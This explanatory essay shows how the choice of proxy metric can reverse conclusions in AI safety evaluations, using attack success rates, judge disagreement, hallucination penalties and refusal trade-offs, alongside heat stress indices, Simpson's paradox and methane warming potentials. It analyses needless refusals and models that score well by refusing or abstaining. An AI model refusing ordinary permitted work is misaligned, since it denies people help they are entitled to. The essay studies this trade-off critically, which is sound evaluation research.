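# How the choice of proxy metric can reverse conclusions of AI safety evaluations

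## What a proxy metric is and how a conclusion can reverse

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a property they cannot measure directly. Two reasonable proxies for the same property can support opposite conclusions. For example, irrigation lowers the air temperature, which suggests that it relieves heat stress. But it also raises the wet-bulb temperature (the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce at a given heat and humidity), which suggests that it makes heat stress worse. *Commonly used indices disagree about the effect of moisture on heat stress* (Simpson, Brousse and colleagues, 2023) cites a modelling study of India that found both effects and concluded from the rise in wet-bulb temperature that more irrigation could harm people.

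Evaluations of AI safety depend on proxies in the same way. Developers, governments and outside testers want to know whether a language model would help someone commit a crime, whether a new safeguard works, or whether larger models are more honest than smaller ones. They cannot measure safety or honesty directly, so evaluators count something they can observe, such as refusals or correct answers, and infer the property from the count. Social scientists, who developed measurement theory for concepts such as democracy and ideology, call such a property a *construct*. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), an evaluators' guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines a construct as an abstract concept that is "not directly measurable".

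### From construct to conclusion

Several steps separate a construct from a conclusion about it. Adapting a scheme by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) distinguish four levels in *Position*: a broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that apply the definition, and the numbers they produce. The conclusion someone draws from those numbers is a fifth level.

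The attack success rate (ASR) is an example of how the levels fit together. Testers attack a model by trying to make it comply with harmful requests, and the ASR is the share of those requests for which a grader rated the attack a success. A lower ASR is supposed to mean a safer model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) examines when that inference holds.

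The construct here is safety, or more narrowly resistance to misuse. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) points out that broad concepts have several reasonable definitions, which vary between contexts and groups of people. An evaluator therefore has to choose one. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a definition in three parts: a criterion for which responses count as harmful, a population of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. A definition can be precise without being good, as in their example of a rule that a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", which has nothing to do with safety. Most attack studies treat refusal as safe and compliance as unsafe, a definition that researchers increasingly question.

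A full definition fixes an *estimand*, the exact quantity that a reported number is an estimate of. For a single attempt per request it is

α = Pr[ s(L(P), P) = 1 ],

where P is a random request from the population, L(P) is the model's response, and s equals 1 if the response truly meets the criterion for harm and 0 if it does not. Nobody can observe α, because the population is larger than any test and because s represents a perfect application of the criterion.

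The instrument replaces both with something usable. A benchmark takes the place of the population: it is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them, and the rule usually condenses performance into a single score, as Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, describe. A judge takes the place of s. The judge may be a person, a simple rule that searches the response for set phrases, or another language model working from written instructions. With n requests and a judge J that returns 1 or 0, the reported number is

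ASR = [ J(L(P₁), P₁) + … + J(L(Pₙ), Pₙ) ] / n.

Automated judges make large tests affordable, but NAAIMES warns that choosing to automate can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily instead of the construct they care about.

*Measurement validity* is the extent to which an instrument measures what its users say it measures. Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear lack of validity in a benchmark of 160 supposedly harmful requests that other researchers had written from AI companies' usage policies. Some of the requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, did not violate those policies under any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and clearly would not violate it in two. The benchmark's creators had reported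 an attack success rate above 0.80 in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took this as a sign that attacks could defeat an explicit ban. When a benchmark includes such requests, a high attack success rate may mean only that a model answers ordinary questions.

The last step is to draw a claim from the numbers. If one model has an ASR of 0.40 and another 0.65, saying that the second ASR is higher only describes the test results. Saying that the second model would also comply more often with requests outside the test is an inference about estimands. Calling the second model less safe is an evaluation, and it holds only if the estimand captures what people mean by safety. Chouldechova and colleagues take these distinctions from clinical trials, where a treatment with a higher three-year survival rate may not be superior if it also has worse side effects or costs far more.

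### Conclusions as the sign of a difference

Most conclusions from evaluations come down to a sign. Let m(A) and m(B) be the values of a metric m for two systems or situations, and let

Δ = m(B) − m(A).

For a claim that an intervention helps, A is a model without the intervention and B is the same model with it. If m is the ASR, a negative Δ supports the claim. For a claim that one system is safer than another, A and B are two different models. For a claim that some property improves with scale, A is a smaller model and B is a larger one. If the evaluation covers a series of sizes, the slope of a line through the results replaces Δ. The sign of Δ alone determines whether the conclusion is "helps" or "harms", while its size affects how much the result matters.

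Signs also allow comparisons between metrics with different units. Simpson and colleagues note that heat stress indices share no common scale, even when both are in degrees Celsius, so a rise of one degree on one index does not cancel a fall of one degree on another. The directions of the two changes can still be compared if high values mean more danger on both indices. Converting final scores to another unit never changes the sign of Δ, and neither does any other transformation that keeps their order. A reversal therefore requires the two metrics to put the same two systems in a different order.

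In a hypothetical test, two models each receive 100 harmful requests. Model A gives a harmful answer to 30 of them, with an average severity of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Model B gives a harmful answer to 20, with an average severity of 6. B looks safer if the metric is the share of requests that get a harmful answer. If the metric is average severity over all 100 requests, with harmless answers counted as 0, A looks safer because it scores 30 × 2 / 100 = 0.6 and B scores 20 × 6 / 100 = 1.2.

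| Metric (lower is safer) | Model A | Model B | B − A | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 30% | 20% | −10 points | B |
| Average severity per request | 0.6 | 1.2 | +0.6 | A |

Both rows are correct. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 safety benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, so many published benchmarks could produce the first row but not the second.

The same pattern appears in real tests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack study in which a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave them 64% and 36%. With Haiku as A and Sonnet as B, Δ is +16 points under the rule-based judge and −28 points under the ChatGPT-based judge.

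### Sign reversals, inverted metrics and noise

A *sign reversal* occurs when a difference is positive under one metric and negative under another. When comparing two systems, this is also a *rank reversal*, because a different system looks safer under each metric. Both terms apply to the Claude figures.

More often, a change of metric has a milder effect, altering the size of a result without reversing it. *Daytime urban heat stress in North America reduced by irrigation* (Chakraborty, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of North American cities in which irrigation lowered the average daytime maximum temperature by 0.79 °C and the heat index, which accounts for humidity, by 0.58 °C. Sometimes a change of metric barely affects the conclusions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, recomputed every result that involved R-Judge, a test of whether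 models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work. There was good reason to suspect that the metric would matter, because the benchmark's usual score, F1, has no explicit term for safe cases that a model correctly passes, while the alternative, specificity, ignores unsafe cases that it correctly catches. The main conclusions held across four choices of metric, and only one exploratory result depended on the choice.

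An *inverted metric* tends to move in the opposite direction to the construct it is meant to measure. Identifying one means comparing a proxy with the truth, whereas identifying a sign reversal means comparing two proxies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, uses the broader term "proxy–target divergence" for cases where a proxy improves while the target stagnates, worsens or remains uncertain. Detecting this divergence requires measuring the target independently as well as the proxy. A high proxy score alone is not evidence for or against divergence.

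Evaluators can check for inversion on cases with known answers by using the AUROC, the probability that a metric scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. If a deception metric has an AUROC of 0.3 and there are no ties, it scores the honest answer as more deceptive in 70% of pairs that contain one honest and one deceptive answer, so reversing its scores would make it more accurate. Two inverted metrics can also agree perfectly with each other, so agreement between proxies is weaker evidence of their validity than it may seem.

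Sampling noise can reverse the sign of the difference between two models even when the metric stays the same. Suppose a test with 100 requests gives ASRs of 30% and 34% for two models. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.34 × 0.66/100), or about 6.6 percentage points. If 30% and 34% were the true rates, a new set of 100 requests would still put the models in the opposite order about a quarter of the time. With 10,000 requests, the standard error falls to about 0.66 points and such reversals almost never happen. More data doesn't remove a reversal caused by the choice of metric, because it estimates the difference on each metric more precisely and so makes the disagreement more certain.

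The amount of noise depends on the number of test items and on the quantity being estimated. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same average can estimate either, but the uncertainty is larger for the wider population because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of it. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population. Keller, Steed and Bergman observe in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that some published results omit error bars. Adding them would help with noise, but even a narrow confidence interval doesn't show that the metric measures the right quantity.

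### Why a reversal does not identify the faulty metric

If two metrics measured the same construct without error, they would always rank two systems in the same order. A reversal that persists with more data therefore means that the metrics measure different constructs, that at least one measures its construct badly, or both. The reversal alone does not show which. Wallach and colleagues separate the conceptual question of whether a definition reflects what people want it to from the operational question of whether the instrument applies that definition well. Conceptual and operational problems need different fixes.

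Better counting would not make the two rows of the invented table agree, because they use different definitions of safety. Safety can sensibly mean either how often a model gives harmful answers or how much harm those answers could do. A regulator worried about rare disasters would choose the severity metric, while a company running a homework helper for children might care more about frequency.

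The Claude figures look more like an operational failure, since both judges were meant to recognise the same successes. Chouldechova and colleagues read inversions of that size as a clear sign of invalid measurement. The four percentages do not show whether the rule made the errors, ChatGPT did, or each erred on different responses. To find out, somebody would have to read the responses and judge them against an explicit criterion.

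Heat stress researchers have had a similar argument. Simpson and colleagues found that a different index would have reversed the conclusion of a drought study, but added that this did not necessarily make the original choice wrong. TC Chakraborty, who led the North American simulations, goes further, calling wet-bulb temperature "likely an unreliable proxy" for effects on human health (quoted in Grasty, 2025, *It's Not the Heat—It's the Irrigation*). Supporting that view requires evidence from outside the competing indices, such as how closely each one tracks heat strain in people's bodies.

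In measurement theory, convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct. When two such measures lead to opposite conclusions, that is evidence against convergent validity, but it doesn't show where the problem lies. Predictive validity is how well a measure predicts an outcome that matters, and it can favour one metric over the other. AI safety evaluators often have little evidence of predictive validity, because the outcome is a harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has recorded. Even a metric validated in one context may fail in another.

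Several parts of a metric can cause a reversal. An index weights its components, and different weights can turn a rise into a fall. A metric also covers a particular length of time or number of attempts, and it measures only some effects. The judge that scores responses makes errors, sometimes more for one system than for another. A test's format and setting can change how a model behaves. Several of these choices vary at once for some constructs, such as the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning, meaning how closely the reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

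## The weights inside an index

An index combines several measurements into one number, and its weights set how much of one component offsets a given amount of another. The weights affect whether the index improves or worsens only when some components improve and others get worse. Irrigation and drought, for example, each push temperature and humidity in opposite directions, so the weights in a heat stress index can determine whether it rises or falls. The same arithmetic applies to metrics that convert methane into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, and to language model evaluations that weigh correct answers against wrong ones or harmful answers against needless refusals.

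### The exchange rate between heat and humidity

Most heat stress indices are functions of the air temperature T and the relative humidity h, which is the amount of water vapour in the air as a percentage of the most it can hold at that temperature. Some also include wind and sunlight. If U(T, h) is the value of an index, Simpson and colleagues describe its weights by the ratio

M = (∂U/∂T) / (∂U/∂h).

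The numerator is the rise in the index per degree of warming at constant humidity, and the denominator is the rise per percentage point of humidity at constant temperature. M is therefore the number of percentage points of humidity that raise the index as much as one degree of warming. A low M means that the index gives humidity a lot of weight relative to temperature. Rescaling the index multiplies both derivatives by the same factor, so M stays the same. Researchers can therefore compare M across indices with different scales.

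Suppose an intervention cools the air by c degrees and raises its humidity by r points. For small changes, the index changes by about

ΔU ≈ −c (∂U/∂T) + r (∂U/∂h) = (∂U/∂h) (r − Mc).

As long as extra humidity raises the index, ∂U/∂h is positive and ΔU has the same sign as r − Mc. The index therefore gets worse exactly when the rise in humidity exceeds M times the fall in temperature.

Suppose irrigation cools the air by 2 °C and adds 15 points of humidity. On an index with an M of 5, a 10-point rise in humidity would cancel the cooling, so the 15-point rise makes heat stress worse. On an index with an M of 15, it would take a 30-point rise to cancel the cooling, so the same change in weather reduces heat stress. The two effects cancel exactly when M is 15/2, or 7.5 points per degree.

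M depends on the weather as well as the index. Two of the indices that Simpson and colleagues examined respond mainly to temperature at 20 °C and below. These are the US National Weather Service's heat index and the Universal Thermal Climate Index (UTCI), which models the heat balance of a 74 kg person walking. Below 26.7 °C the heat index equals the air temperature, so no amount of humidity can offset cooling. Wet-bulb temperature, by contrast, has a low M even in cool air, where the body needs to evaporate little sweat and humidity should hardly matter.

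In hot and humid air, such as 35 °C and 80% humidity, all the indices have a low M and roughly agree. This makes physiological sense because the body cools itself by evaporating sweat, and moist air slows evaporation. The indices disagree again in hot, dry air, around 40 °C and 20% humidity, where the heat index and the UTCI have a higher M than the others. The UTCI's M is higher because its underlying model limits how fast a person can sweat. Once a person is sweating as fast as they can and all the sweat evaporates, slightly moister air need not reduce their cooling.

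The UTCI and wet-bulb temperature agree most closely when the wet-bulb temperature is about 35 °C, which now happens only in some places for a few hours at a time. In more ordinary heat they can easily conflict. Researchers can often predict such a conflict from typical local weather before running a climate model.

### Two conclusions that depended on the index

Simpson and colleagues identify two studies whose conclusions another index would have reversed. One is *Moist heat stress extremes in India enhanced by irrigation* (2020), in which Mishra, Ambika and colleagues based their conclusion on the rise in wet-bulb temperature. They found that irrigation cooled the land surface by 1 °C and the air by 0.5 °C. But it also made the air more humid, and the cooler surface made the lowest layer of the atmosphere shallower, which increased the combined heat and moisture content of the air near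 the ground. They estimated that the resulting increase in moist heat stress affected about 37–46 million people in South Asia.

According to Simpson and colleagues, the study's results for extreme conditions (the 95th percentile) also included a fall in the heat index, which was not mentioned in the text. Other researchers disputed the amount of irrigation in such models. Jha, Mondal and colleagues (2022) used more realistic volumes in *Limited influence of irrigation on pre-monsoon heat stress in the Indo-Gangetic Plain* and found that irrigation lowered extreme air temperatures by less than 1 °C and raised extreme wet-bulb temperatures by 0.22 °C, compared with 3–6 °C in an earlier modelling study. Both effects were smaller with these volumes but still had opposite signs.

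The other study is about drought. Wouters et al. (2022), in *Soil drought can mitigate deadly heat stress*, estimated how selected heatwaves would have developed if the soil had started with its average moisture for that location. They found that dry soil in the morning reduced the afternoon's heat stress anomaly by about 5%, and concluded that drought makes heatwaves slightly less deadly even though it makes them hotter. They also questioned proposals to cool places by wetting the ground. Their index was

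Tₛ = WBT + 4.5 (1 − h²),

where WBT is the wet-bulb temperature and h is the relative humidity as a fraction. The second term is larger in dry air, which slightly reduces the weight on humidity. If humidity rises from 30% to 50%, for example, this term falls by 0.72 °C.

Simpson and colleagues recalculated the result with seven other indices, using this study's changes in temperature and humidity. For each index, they computed the rank correlation between the change in humidity and the change in heat stress. A positive correlation means that wetter soil tended to go with more heat stress.

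| Index | Rank correlation with the change in humidity |
|---|---|
| Wet-bulb temperature | 0.94 |
| Tₛ, the study's own index | 0.83 |
| Simplified wet-bulb globe temperature | 0.75 |
| Humidex | 0.50 |
| Indoor wet-bulb globe temperature | 0.24 |
| Heat index | −0.37 |
| Apparent temperature | −0.61 |
| UTCI | −0.95 |

All eight numbers come from the same simulated heatwaves. A researcher who had started with the UTCI would have found an almost perfect relationship in the opposite direction and might have recommended wetting the ground.

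### Why evaporation cannot lower wet-bulb temperature

Wet-bulb temperature is a poor test of irrigation because it does not change when water evaporates into air using only the air's own heat. It is the temperature the air reaches if this evaporation continues until the air is saturated. If some of the water evaporates beforehand, the air becomes cooler and more humid, but it still reaches the same temperature at saturation.

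Evaporation alone raises humidity by just enough to cancel the cooling on the wet-bulb scale. Any index with a higher M than wet-bulb temperature will therefore show an improvement, and any index with a lower M will show a worsening. Real irrigation has other effects on the atmosphere that can raise the wet-bulb temperature. Simpson and colleagues therefore expect studies of soil moisture or vegetation to find that wet-bulb temperature stays the same or rises, in wet and dry places alike. If they are right, a rise in wet-bulb temperature is weak evidence that irrigation harms people, because a fall was unlikely to begin with.

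In North American simulations by Chakraborty and colleagues, irrigation lowered the average daytime maximum temperature by 0.79 °C across more than 1,600 urban areas and raised the minimum relative humidity by 2.72 points. The ratio of these changes gives a break-even M of about 3.4 points per degree. This is a rough guide because it comes from averages, but it shows that an index would need to weight humidity heavily for irrigation to look harmful. Over the whole simulated region, irrigation lowered the maximum heat index in 91.5% of grid cells and the maximum humidex, Canada's equivalent, in 91.2%, but it raised the maximum wet-bulb temperature in 50.9%.

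Chakraborty and colleagues also calculated the wet-bulb globe temperature (WBGT), an international standard for heat stress at work. In spite of the similar name, it changed in the opposite direction to wet-bulb temperature and fell in 77.1% of grid cells. Its outdoor formula is

WBGT = 0.1 T + 0.7 Tₙ + 0.2 T_g,

where Tₙ is the natural wet-bulb temperature, which also depends on sun and wind, and T_g is the temperature of a black globe that absorbs sunlight. Irrigation raised Tₙ, which has 70% of the weight, and yet the index fell.

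This can happen because a component's effect on the index is its weight multiplied by its change. In a hypothetical city where Tₙ rises by 0.1 °C while T and T_g each fall by 0.8 °C, the three contributions are +0.07, −0.08 and −0.16, so WBGT falls by 0.17 °C even though Tₙ, the component with the largest weight, rises.

Whether the metrics disagree also depends on the intervention. When Chakraborty and colleagues simulated the effect of building cities instead of irrigating farmland, wet-bulb temperature and WBGT changed in the same direction. Because two metrics that agree in one evaluation can conflict in another, past agreement is not a good reason to drop one of them.

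Even two versions of one index can differ. Chen, Achugbu and colleagues, in *Heat Stress Induced by Irrigation over the US Great Plains*, used a simplified WBGT that needs only temperature and humidity:

0.567 T + 0.393 e + 3.94,

where e is the pressure of the water vapour in the air, in hectopascals. A rise of one hectopascal cancels a fall of 0.393/0.567, or about 0.69 °C. On this version, irrigation made the hottest extremes in central Nebraska more than 2 °C worse. Wet-bulb temperature also rose, while the heat index fell. The region and the amount of irrigation differed from those in the study by Chakraborty and colleagues, so the formula may explain only part of the conflict over WBGT. But Simpson and colleagues call the simplified version a poor approximation of the full index.

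### Evidence from deaths and illness

Health data could in principle determine the weights, since the best index ought to be the one that best predicts harm. Mishra et al. and Wouters et al. used mortality data to justify their choice of index, but according to Simpson et al., neither group showed that its index did better than the alternatives.

No single metric has performed best in larger comparisons. *Optimal heat stress metric for modelling heat-related mortality* (Lo, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested eight metrics against warm-season deaths in 604 locations across 39 countries. Metrics with little or no adjustment for humidity fitted best in about 40% of countries, and apparent temperature, which combines temperature, humidity and wind, fitted best in another 40%. The pattern had no obvious link to climate zone. Air temperature alone and the humidity-based metrics gave similar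 estimates of heat-related deaths.

In *Regional variation in the role of humidity on city-level heat-related mortality*, Guo, Mistry and colleagues (2024) found that, across 739 cities, air temperature predicted deaths well where hotter weather reliably came with lower relative humidity. Indices that include humidity did better where the two were nearly unrelated or tended to rise together. One explanation is that when humidity closely follows temperature, a temperature reading already provides most of the information that a humidity reading would add.

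If that is right, it limits what mortality data can show about irrigation. These studies rely on natural variation in the weather, but the combination of temperature and humidity that irrigation produces may be rare without it. An index could predict deaths well in a city where hot days are dry, yet be wrong about whether making those days cooler and more humid would raise or lower deaths. Testing the weights properly would require health data from places where irrigation or something similar had changed the weather.

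Smaller and more recent studies are also inconclusive. *Cause-specific heat-related mortality in Rio de Janeiro city* compares air temperature with the heat index and finds no robust evidence in favour of either. *Impact of humidity on heat-related hospitalization risk on a global scale* (Lee, Temple and Vicedo-Cabrera, 2026) reports preliminary results for hospital admissions in Switzerland. Extreme heat was associated with fewer cardiovascular admissions in every city when measured by air temperature, but with a 13% increase in risk in Lausanne when measured by wet-bulb temperature. The 95% confidence interval for the Lausanne estimate ran from a 20% decrease to a 60% increase, so noise could easily explain the reversal.

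Evidence about the body's response to heat is less evenly balanced. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a comparison in which WBGT explained heat strain best, the heat index and humidex came close behind, and wet-bulb temperature ranked near the bottom. They also criticise the common claim that people cannot survive a wet-bulb temperature above 35 °C, because that limit was originally meant for someone "out of the sun, in gale-force winds, doused with water". This evidence is a good reason not to judge irrigation by wet-bulb temperature alone, but it does not establish one set of weights for every population and climate.

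### Wrong answers and abstentions

When a language model does not know the answer to a question, it can guess or admit that it does not know. The score for a wrong answer relative to an admission of ignorance is a weight, and changing that weight can reverse the ranking of two models.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, partly because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a model that is unsure can expect a higher score from guessing than from answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

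OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter article about the same research, gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions with short answers.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better. It also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer costs k points, the score per 100 questions is the number correct minus k times the number wrong. The two models tie when

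22 − 26k = 24 − 75k,

which gives k = 2/49, or about 0.04. Any larger penalty puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. If a wrong answer costs as much as a correct one earns, the scores are −4 and −51.

A penalty of 0.04 is tiny. If a wrong answer loses k points, a model with probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering and 0 from abstaining. It should answer only if p is greater than k/(1 + k), which is about 4% when k is 0.04. The accuracy ranking therefore suits only people who would want an answer even if it had less than a 4% chance of being right. The same figure can be calculated from the table. For every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini and got 2 more right, and 2/51 is about 4%.

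If evaluators want a model to answer only when it is more than t confident, they can set the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of systems that look up documents before answering, uses a penalty of 4, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%. Ordinary accuracy has no penalty, so its threshold is zero.

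Whether to tell the model about the penalty is a separate choice. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* did not tell the systems, in order to measure how readily each product abstains by default. Kalai and colleagues would state the threshold in the instructions for each question. They argue that if the threshold is hidden, only a model that is always correct can be best in general, because a cautious model scores best under a high penalty and a bold one under a low penalty. A model that knows the threshold can adjust how readily it answers, so one model could score best at every setting.

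Stating the threshold makes a test fairer to the models but doesn't settle which threshold matters. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm from a wrong answer, but that this harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They accept somewhat arbitrary or even random thresholds if the instructions state them. Someone choosing a model for medical advice would still need to check the results at a high threshold, where wrong answers are penalized heavily, and could reasonably ignore the rest.

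Similar reversals appeared in 2026. The independent tester Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge with an index from −100 to 100. The index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. A score of zero means equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. In one set of results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked first on accuracy with 57% but scored 20 on the index, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 55% and an index score of 33. Subtracting the index from the accuracy implies that GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of questions wrongly, compared with 22% for Gemini. Gemini ranks higher at any penalty above 2/15 (about 0.13), which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 12%.

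In later results from Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index by 44 to 43. Repeating the test might reverse a one-point lead, so this is weaker evidence than the case of GPT-5.5 and Gemini that the ranking really depends on the metric.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate. The best result in the later set was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that few people would choose as a source of facts. A model that knows little can still get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer whenever it is unsure. Counting only errors is therefore as extreme a choice of weights as counting only correct answers.

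### The mix of cases

An average also weights each type of case by its share of the total. In an older example, from self-driving technology, Tesla published crash rates that were lower for cars with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on than for cars without it. In the early 2020s the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted the figures for road type and driver age, and the apparent benefit became an apparent disadvantage. Drivers tend to use Autopilot on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads with or without it.

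Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that assisted driving has a crash rate 10% higher than unassisted driving on every type of road.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles on motorways | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Crashes per million miles on other roads | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Share of miles on motorways | 40% | 90% |
| Crashes per million miles overall | 2.2 | 1.32 |

The overall rate is 40% lower with assistance, even though the rate on each type of road is higher. If assisted cars drove the same mix of roads as unassisted ones, their rate would be 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.6 × 3.3 = 2.42, which is 10% higher than the unassisted rate. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

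In this example, any mix of roads leads to the same conclusion as long as both groups are given the same mix. The choice of mix would matter if assistance were safer on motorways and more dangerous elsewhere. Adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. If drivers switch the system off in heavy rain and nobody records the weather, adjusting for road and age will not remove the advantage the system gets from being used in better weather.

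Evaluators of language models avoid part of this problem by giving every model the same questions. But each category's share of the questions still acts as a weight. Suppose model A complies with 10% of requests for help with fraud and 40% of requests for help with hacking, while model B complies with 30% and 20%. A has the lower attack success rate if fraud makes up more than half of the benchmark, and B has the lower rate if hacking does. The benchmark's creators may have set these shares without thinking about it, for instance because fraud requests were easier to write.

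### Refusals and harmful compliance

A language model can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Making a model more cautious usually reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second, so anyone who combines them into one safety score must decide how much weight to give each.

Many evaluations put no weight on needless refusals. In the safety documentation for its GPT-5.4 Thinking model, OpenAI's primary metric for a set of difficult test conversations was "not_unsafe", which records whether the model avoided producing content that company policy forbids. A model that refused every request could get a perfect score on it. The metric is reasonable for testing forbidden output, but a higher score does not necessarily mean a better model overall.

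Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, makes a related objection to labels that record only whether a model refused or answered. A refusal could mean that the model was safe, too cautious, incapable of the task or confused about the instruction. In a small pilot, Reynolds judged task success separately from policy compliance. Of 54 responses, 46 complied with policy but only 36 fully succeeded at the task. A single pass rate would have to use one of these standards or mix them.

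Mixing them fixes a weight even if nobody chooses it. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model helps with and R the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A combined cost is

H + cR,

where c is the cost of a needless refusal relative to a harmful answer. In another hypothetical comparison, model A has an H of 4% and an R of 20%, and model B has 7% and 5%. They tie when 4 + 20c = 7 + 5c, so c = 0.2. A is better for anyone who thinks that one harmful answer is worse than five needless refusals, and B is better for anyone who thinks the opposite.

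If the evaluators count failures over a pooled set of requests, c is the number of harmless requests divided by the number of harmful ones. With 400 harmful and 40 harmless requests, A fails 16 + 8 = 24 times and B fails 28 + 2 = 30 times. With 400 of each, A fails 16 + 80 = 96 times and B fails 28 + 20 = 48 times. Adding 360 harmless requests reverses the ranking, although neither model's behaviour has changed.

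Most people's requests are harmless, so a test set that matched real use would contain very few harmful requests and would give needless refusals nearly all the weight. But a needless refusal usually wastes a little of someone's time, whereas some harmful answers could contribute to a death. To reflect both facts, a score needs to combine how often each failure occurs with a separate judgement of how bad it is, including how severe the harmful answers are.

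## Time horizons and numbers of attempts

Some outcomes depend on how much time passes or how many attempts are made. The heating from a greenhouse gas changes over the decades after its release, and someone who sends a harmful request to a language model 100 times is more likely to get an answer than someone who sends it once. These outcomes can be plotted as curves over time or number of attempts, but a metric usually measures only one point on each curve. Unless one option's curve stays below the other's throughout (dominance), the curves cross and the ranking of the two options reverses at the crossing.

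### Methane over 20 and 100 years

Methane traps far more heat than the same mass of carbon dioxide, but it lasts only about 12 years in the atmosphere on average. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit will stay there for millennia. Climate policy puts the two gases on one scale with the global warming potential (GWP). Lynch, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Demonstrating GWP*, define it as the heating effect of a gas, added up over a chosen number of years after its release, relative to the same quantity of carbon dioxide:

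GWP over H years = (heat trapped in H years by 1 kg of the gas) / (heat trapped in H years by 1 kg of CO₂).

GWP20 and GWP100 use horizons of 20 and 100 years. For methane from fossil fuels, the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, currently gives a GWP20 of about 83 and a GWP100 of 29.8. The ratio of methane's heating to carbon dioxide's falls as the horizon lengthens because methane does nearly all its heating in the first few decades, while carbon dioxide keeps heating.

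Suppose that technology A emits 1,000 kg of carbon dioxide for each unit of output, and technology B emits 600 kg of carbon dioxide and 8 kg of methane. If one kilogram of methane counts as g kilograms of carbon dioxide, B's total is 600 + 8g. The technologies tie when

600 + 8g = 1,000,

which gives g = 50. The two common horizons fall on either side of this value.

| Horizon | Value of g | A (kg CO₂-equivalent) | B (kg CO₂-equivalent) | Lower emissions |
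|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 83 | 1,000 | 1,264 | A |
| 100 years | 29.8 | 1,000 | 838 | B |
| 500 years | 10 | 1,000 | 680 | B |

B traps more heat at first because of its methane, but A overtakes it after very roughly 45 years, based on interpolation between the values for 20 and 100 years.

The break-even value is the carbon dioxide that B saves divided by the methane it adds, here 400/8 = 50. Changing the horizon from 20 to 100 years reverses the ranking only if this value lies between 29.8 and 83. If B emitted 4 kg of methane, the break-even value would be 100, and B would look better on both horizons. If it emitted 20 kg, the value would be 20, and A would look better on both.

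Real choices often fall in the contested range. In a 2018 review of climate metrics, Paul Balcombe and colleagues found that published estimates of the carbon dioxide equivalent of one gram of methane ranged from 4 to 199 grams, with most between 20 and 80. They also compared natural gas with other shipping fuels, and the choice of metric and horizon could change the ranking. Ships that run on natural gas resemble technology B because they emit less carbon dioxide but release some unburned methane.

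There is no physical reason to prefer one time horizon over another. A short horizon suits someone who wants to limit warming over the next few decades, and a long one suits someone who cares more about warming that later generations will inherit. Balcombe and colleagues recommended testing technologies on both, and warned that using only a 20-year horizon neglects the lasting effect of carbon dioxide.

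### Adding up emissions while methane falls

GWP100 can also give the wrong direction of change when people use total emissions over many years as a guide to temperature. The total works for carbon dioxide, which accumulates, so the warming it causes is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide emitted so far. Methane breaks down, so if a source emits it at a steady rate, the amount in the air levels off after a few decades, once removal balances emission. If the source then shrinks, the amount in the air falls, and so does most of the warming, even though the total emitted keeps rising.

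GWP100 counts each tonne of methane as a positive quantity of carbon dioxide, so the running total cannot fall. Lynch and colleagues simulated a source that emitted 4 million tonnes of methane a year for 50 years and then declined to zero over the next 50. During the decline, the warming from the source fell while the GWP100 total kept growing. They concluded that in this period GWP100 "does not even indicate the correct direction of temperature change". They conceded that GWP100 was not designed to be added up over time, so the fault arguably lies with the people who use it that way.

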